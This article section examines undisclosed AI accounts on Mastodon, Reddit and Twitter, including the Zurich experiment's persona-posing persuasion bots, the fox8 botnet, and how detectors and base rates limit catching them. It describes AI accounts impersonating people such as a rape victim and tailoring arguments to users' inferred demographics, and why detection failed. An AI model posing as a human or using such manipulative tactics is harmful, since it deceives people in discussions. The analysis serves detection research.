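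## Undisclosed AI accounts on live discussion platforms

The agents on Moltbook openly called themselves agents. On an ordinary platform, an AI can post among thousands of people for months under a human-looking name, and usually nobody tells the other users afterwards which accounts were AI. The best-documented cases come from Mastodon, Reddit and Twitter. The operators themselves revealed the Reddit and Twitter accounts, deliberately in one case and by accident in the other.

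### Bots and people on a Mastodon server

In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) ran an experiment on their own server on Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host. People and bots discussed politics in three rounds of four days each. The bots ran on GPT-4, Llama 2 or Claude 2, all now several generations old. After each round, the human participants had to say which accounts were bots. They knew that some were, but they were right only 42% of the time.

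That looks worse than tossing a coin, but chance level was 50% only if half the accounts were bots or if people called half of them bots. In general, somebody who guesses at random gets

accuracy = b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − s)

where b is the share of accounts that are bots and s is the share that the guesser calls bots. If 70% of the accounts were bots and people called only 30% of them bots, random guessing would be right 42% of the time. The participants didn't know the ratio, so they could easily have expected too few bots. The score therefore doesn't show that the bots seemed more human than the people did. University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, the announcement of the study, gives neither the ratio nor the number of participants, so its figure of 58% wrong answers comes without a chance level or a margin of error.

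The researchers wrote ten personas based on earlier software-assisted human accounts that had successfully spread misinformation. The bots had to comment concisely and connect world events to personal experience. Two of the least detected personas were women who shared political opinions and were organised and capable of strategic thinking. The university infers that bots told to be good at spreading misinformation are also good at hiding that they are bots. Two personas are weak evidence for that, and they may have been detected less because of how their descriptions made the models write.

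Radivojevic and colleagues also found that a bot's persona affected people's judgments much more than its underlying model did. But each round used a different model, so differences between models can't be separated from differences between people's first, second and third attempts. If people improved with practice while the bots became harder to detect, the two effects could have cancelled out.

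### The Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView

Unlike the Mastodon participants, members of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView did not know that some of the accounts were bots. People post opinions on this forum for others to argue against, and they award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts there to test how persuasive language models are. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

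*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. For some comments, a separate model first read the poster's history and estimated their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The system then wrote 16 candidate replies, had a language model compare them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. Most of the comments came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B, and others came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

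According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers told the moderators that they had not written the comments themselves but had checked each one for harm before posting it. This check would also have let them catch a refusal or another obvious slip.

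No member of the forum publicly exposed the experiment, though some may have had private suspicions. The researchers told the moderators about it on March 17, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on April 26. Reddit said it hadn't known about the experiment either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to stop publication, saying the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the researchers withdrew their draft paper.

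Ho (2025) reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, while the experiment was still running, hiding their posts from other people without telling the account holder. The remaining 13 together made 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily posts, or about 0.2%. Reddit's hit rate was 62%, but there is no matching false-alarm rate, and a spam filter may flag a new account for its behaviour without detecting that a model wrote its text.

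### What the archive of comments shows

Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the archive's 1,532 comments, which came from 33 accounts, using a language model to label the argumentative moves in each. They then compared the results with earlier studies of human arguments on the same forum.

| Feature | Share of the AI comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93.3% |
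| Cites an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 72.6% |
| Appeals to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Claims an identity, such as a profession or nationality | 42.9% |

In the earlier studies, most human counter-arguments did not appeal to any authority, and those that did relied on personal experience more often than on outside sources. People also agreed about as often as they disagreed. Jaidka and Ahmed call the AI accounts' difference from these human patterns a "discursive signature."

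This signature isn't yet a detection method. The human comments used for comparison come from other threads, and some of the difference could come from the task, since the AI accounts were there to argue against people's views. The false-alarm rate is also unknown. A person who disagrees politely, cites a study and mentions their own job would match the signature, and a debating forum attracts such people.

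A better test would use the archive to train a classifier on some accounts and test it on others, with human replies from the same threads. This would show whether anybody could have detected the AI accounts from wording alone. The archive's comments have a median length of 226 words, and the average account wrote 46 of them, or roughly 10,000 words, which is far more text than a group chat member provides. Researchers could also check whether each account's claims about itself were consistent, because the archive contains about 20 comments per account that claim an identity.

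### The fox8 botnet and its refusal messages

In 2023, careless operators exposed more than a thousand AI accounts on Twitter. Models such as ChatGPT refuse some requests with a standard apology that begins with words like "as an AI language model", and software that posts everything a model produces posts these apologies too. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched about seven months of tweets for that phrase and found it in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

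Even this phrase was poor evidence by itself. When Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts by hand, 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. The researchers then noticed that many of the bot-like accounts linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news. They identified the 1,140 accounts in their search results that linked to any of these sites as the "fox8" botnet.

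The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted stolen selfies, mixed original tweets with replies and retweets, and followed one another. Two bots were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had used the phrase. Of the 1,205 tweets that revealed the bots, 81% were refusals to write something harmful, and another 12% came from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter.

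The detectors of the time did badly:

- Botometer, which used more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and connections, caught almost none of the bots. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed.
- GPTZero gave near-zero AI probabilities even to the tweets in which the model had identified itself.
- OpenAI's own detector, which the company had released that January, recognised the refusals but gave the bots' other tweets scores across its whole range.

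Yang and Menczer averaged the OpenAI detector's scores over each account's tweets. On the 1,140 bots and an equal number of human accounts, the best threshold gave an F1 of 0.84. If the scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads that Yang and Menczer report, the threshold caught about 97% of the bots but wrongly flagged about 34% of the people, which is consistent with that F1.

Yang and Menczer tried the method on 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets, and it flagged 815, or 41%. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets, and text as short as "thank you" or "amen" scored above the threshold.

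Detectors have improved since then, and newer ones do much better on these same accounts when they can pool each account's tweets. Operators also still make careless mistakes. Diario Junio's *Granjas de bots* (2026) reports that in September 2026 some accounts on X (formerly Twitter) posted political replies that still carried labels such as "Reply11:" from the software behind them. Such labels show automation but not whether a language model wrote the reply, and they don't help detect operators who check their output.

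### Why most flagged accounts can be human

A detector can perform well in a test with equal numbers of humans and AIs and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags on a real platform. This happens when AI accounts are rare. Suppose that 1% of a platform's 10,000 accounts are AI, and that a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 90 of the 100 AI accounts, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 humans. Only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts, or about 15%, are AI. In general,

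precision = b × H ÷ (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

where b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The table shows the share of flagged accounts that really are AI, for two detectors that both catch 90% of AI accounts.

| Share of accounts that are AI | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

The same detector is therefore much more useful in a small group that knows it has an AI member than on a platform that scans everyone. If one of a group's eight members is an AI, the base rate is 12.5%, and a flag from the first detector would be right 72% of the time.

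A detector's precision falls when AI-written posts are rarer, so published precision figures are easy to misread. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of the run-up to the 2024 US election, used a detector of AI-written posts that had a precision of 87% to 97% on its test data. If half of those test posts were AI-written, the detector's precision would be only 6% to 25% on a platform where 1% of posts were AI-written.

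Even a good detector may be little help in estimating the base rate. In the worked example it flags 5.85% of all accounts, nearly six times the true share. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this:

b = (share flagged − F) ÷ (H − F)

But the correction needs a very exact false-alarm rate. Assuming a rate of 4.5% gives an estimate of 1.6% AI accounts, while assuming 5.5% gives 0.4%. One way to measure the rate is to run the detector on text written before ChatGPT was released. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) did this with Change.org petitions, and its detector labelled 8.8% of those from early 2022 as AI-generated. The rate for chat messages may be quite different, since petitions are longer and more formal.

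Studies of Reddit as a whole have similar limitations. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) covers 223,775 comments from 149 communities and finds no sign that AI-written comments increased faster in communities where people ask for information than in others. This comparison doesn't measure how common such comments are, because an equal rise everywhere would cancel out. One of the study's two detectors was also reliable only for comments written by GPT-4o.

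A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. In the worked example, 77% of accounts that failed two independent checks with the same error rates would be AI. Two detectors that both analyze the text aren't independent, because a person whose formal English triggers one will probably trigger the other. A more useful second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as where an account's links lead or whether it can answer a question about shared context.

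### Suspecting too many people

People make the base-rate problem worse because they often mistake humans for AI. Participants in the three-person task chats accused their human teammates nearly as often as their AI ones. In a community where 1% of members are AI, accusations at those rates would be right about 1.1% of the time, hardly better than choosing members at random. Most respondents in the no-AI condition of *AI-human hybrid conversations* also believed that an AI had taken part.

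In both studies, researchers asked people about AI, which probably raised their suspicions. But people also make strong claims unprompted. In the comments on Retraction Watch's report on the Zurich experiment, one reader had no doubt that the members of their small video-game forum were human, and said they knew many of them well. Another reader advised them to double-check, because Reddit was "basically 95% bots at this point".

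Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, gave a very different picture in Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). He said that bots were a small percentage of the accounts posting about politics and that anyone in a political argument was probably arguing with a real person. AI accounts have become much easier to run in the two years since. His estimate could also have missed bots because, as Axios notes, researchers mostly found bot networks through chance encounters and tips.

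Political disagreement can make people more likely to suspect that an account is a bot. After strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that accounts supporting Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and Britain's Reform UK had gone quiet, supposedly because they were Russian bots. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined the claims and found no notable decline in activity. The evidence in the posts was therefore false, though the accounts could still be bots, since a bot can run on a computer anywhere.

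Warning people about bots could backfire. Yang and Menczer recommend public education but also cite research suggesting that such warnings may strengthen people's existing biases. If AI accounts are rare and a warning makes people more likely to accuse everyone of being a bot, nearly all the extra accusations will be against humans.

### Detecting a campaign instead of an account

A platform can sometimes tell that AI accounts are active without knowing which ones they are. Suppose that people post 1,000 messages on a topic in an hour, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of them. It will flag about 50 messages in a typical hour, with a standard deviation of about seven. If a campaign adds 40 AI messages and the detector catches 90% of them, the number rises to about 86, roughly five standard deviations above normal. An analyst could be confident that something had changed, even though people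 wrote about 50 of the 86 flagged messages.

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, builds a method on this principle. Grimme used a GPT model to write artificial messages, mixed them into streams of real ones, and compared several detectors that score single messages. RoBERTa, the same kind of classifier that earlier studies trained on tweets, did best. The method then pools RoBERTa's scores by time window, by user, and by topic. A campaign should appear as a cluster of high scores in at least one of these groupings.

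The method recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. Applied to posts from the 2024 US presidential election, it showed increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, time windows and new topics. The artificial campaigns provide stronger evidence because Grimme knew which messages were AI-written. The election posts had no such labels to check the results against, and detectors can fall to chance level on text from models they weren't trained on.

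*Lost in Transformation*, an earlier study of the same problem, found that unreliable classifiers could still reveal campaigns that released a large amount of artificial content at once. In the example above, a detector that catches half the AI messages and wrongly flags 30% of the human ones would flag about 300 messages in a normal hour, give or take 14. The campaign of 40 messages would add only 20 flags, which would be hard to notice, but a campaign of 400 would add 200.

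This assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same from one hour to the next. Breaking news could raise it, for example if many people paste the same headline or official statement and the detector misclassifies the formal wording as AI-generated. Analysts would then mistake ordinary reactions to the news for a campaign. Comparing the spike in flagged accounts with those during earlier news events would help, as would checking whether the accounts have anything else in common.

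Pooling comments by topic would have missed the Zurich experiment. Its accounts spread 1,532 comments over 1,515 threads, so almost no thread contained more than one of them. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would have flagged about 350 human posts a day on the forum, give or take 18, and at most 14 a day from the surviving accounts. Pooling by user would have been much more likely to catch the accounts, because each one wrote so many comments.

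Analysts can also look for coordination between accounts, regardless of who wrote the text. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns in which organisers pay people to pose as ordinary supporters, and found similar patterns on several continents. These people have little reason to put in the effort of giving each account its own personality or varying what it does. Language models weaken part of this cue, since they can word one message a thousand different ways for very little money. But campaigns still need to push the same message at the same time, and the fox8 bots were easy to link through their shared websites and dense network of follows.

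Coordination alone doesn't show that an AI is involved. For *Manufactured debate* (2026), Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and other journalists from European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments on their outlets' Instagram and Facebook accounts. They report bot-driven hate speech, political campaigns and commercial spam, with more coordinated activity about Iran than about any other topic. Simple scripts and paid workers can produce all of that. The review *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* concludes that evidence of extensive AI use in real coordinated campaigns is still limited.

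### What platforms do when they can't tell

After the Zurich experiment, Reddit promised better detection of inauthentic accounts. By July 2026 it was using its own AI models to screen accounts from the moment they were created, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam et les faux comptes* (2026). Reddit said it was stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and cancelling nearly two million inauthentic votes. These figures don't show how many of the removed posts came from a language model, how many AI accounts Reddit missed or how many people it punished by mistake.

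Reddit can cancel bought votes without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the post. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that upvotes cost about two cents each, so somebody can spend 40 cents to give a planted post as many upvotes as the posts that chatbots quote. If Reddit detects and cancels those votes, fewer people see the post.

Reddit also asks some accounts to prove that a person runs them, but only when it already suspects otherwise. Novaknown criticises this as too little, but the base-rate calculation gives a reason for it. In the worked example, checking every account would take 10,000 checks to find 100 AI accounts, while checking only flagged accounts would take 585 checks to find 90. Asking for proof also makes false alarms less harmful, because the 495 people flagged by mistake can clear themselves instead of losing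 their accounts. However, some may refuse for privacy reasons, and the ten AI accounts that the detector missed would never face a check.

Checking that a human is behind an account doesn't establish who writes its messages. The Zurich researchers read every comment before posting it, so a person was always available to pass such a check. Human verification mainly makes it harder to run thousands of accounts, which would have been a serious obstacle for the fox8 botnet but a minor one for the Zurich team, which had 34 accounts.

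Account age is a similarly weak signal. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, and Novaknown notes that a company can buy an old Reddit account. Reading what an account has posted takes longer but may reveal more, such as contradictory life stories or repeated links to one obscure website. Even so, Yang and Menczer found that human experts could not easily judge a fox8 bot by inspecting it alone and needed to see what it had in common with the others.

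Volunteer forum moderators have less evidence than the company, which can see connection details and how people type. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that Reddit has been giving more of them access to an AI-powered Rules Hub. Moderators who can't tell whether a model wrote a comment can still remove it under rules against advertising or abuse, which are visible in the comment itself. The false life stories on r/ChangeMyView would have passed such a review, because a reader can't tell from a comment whether the experience it describes is real.
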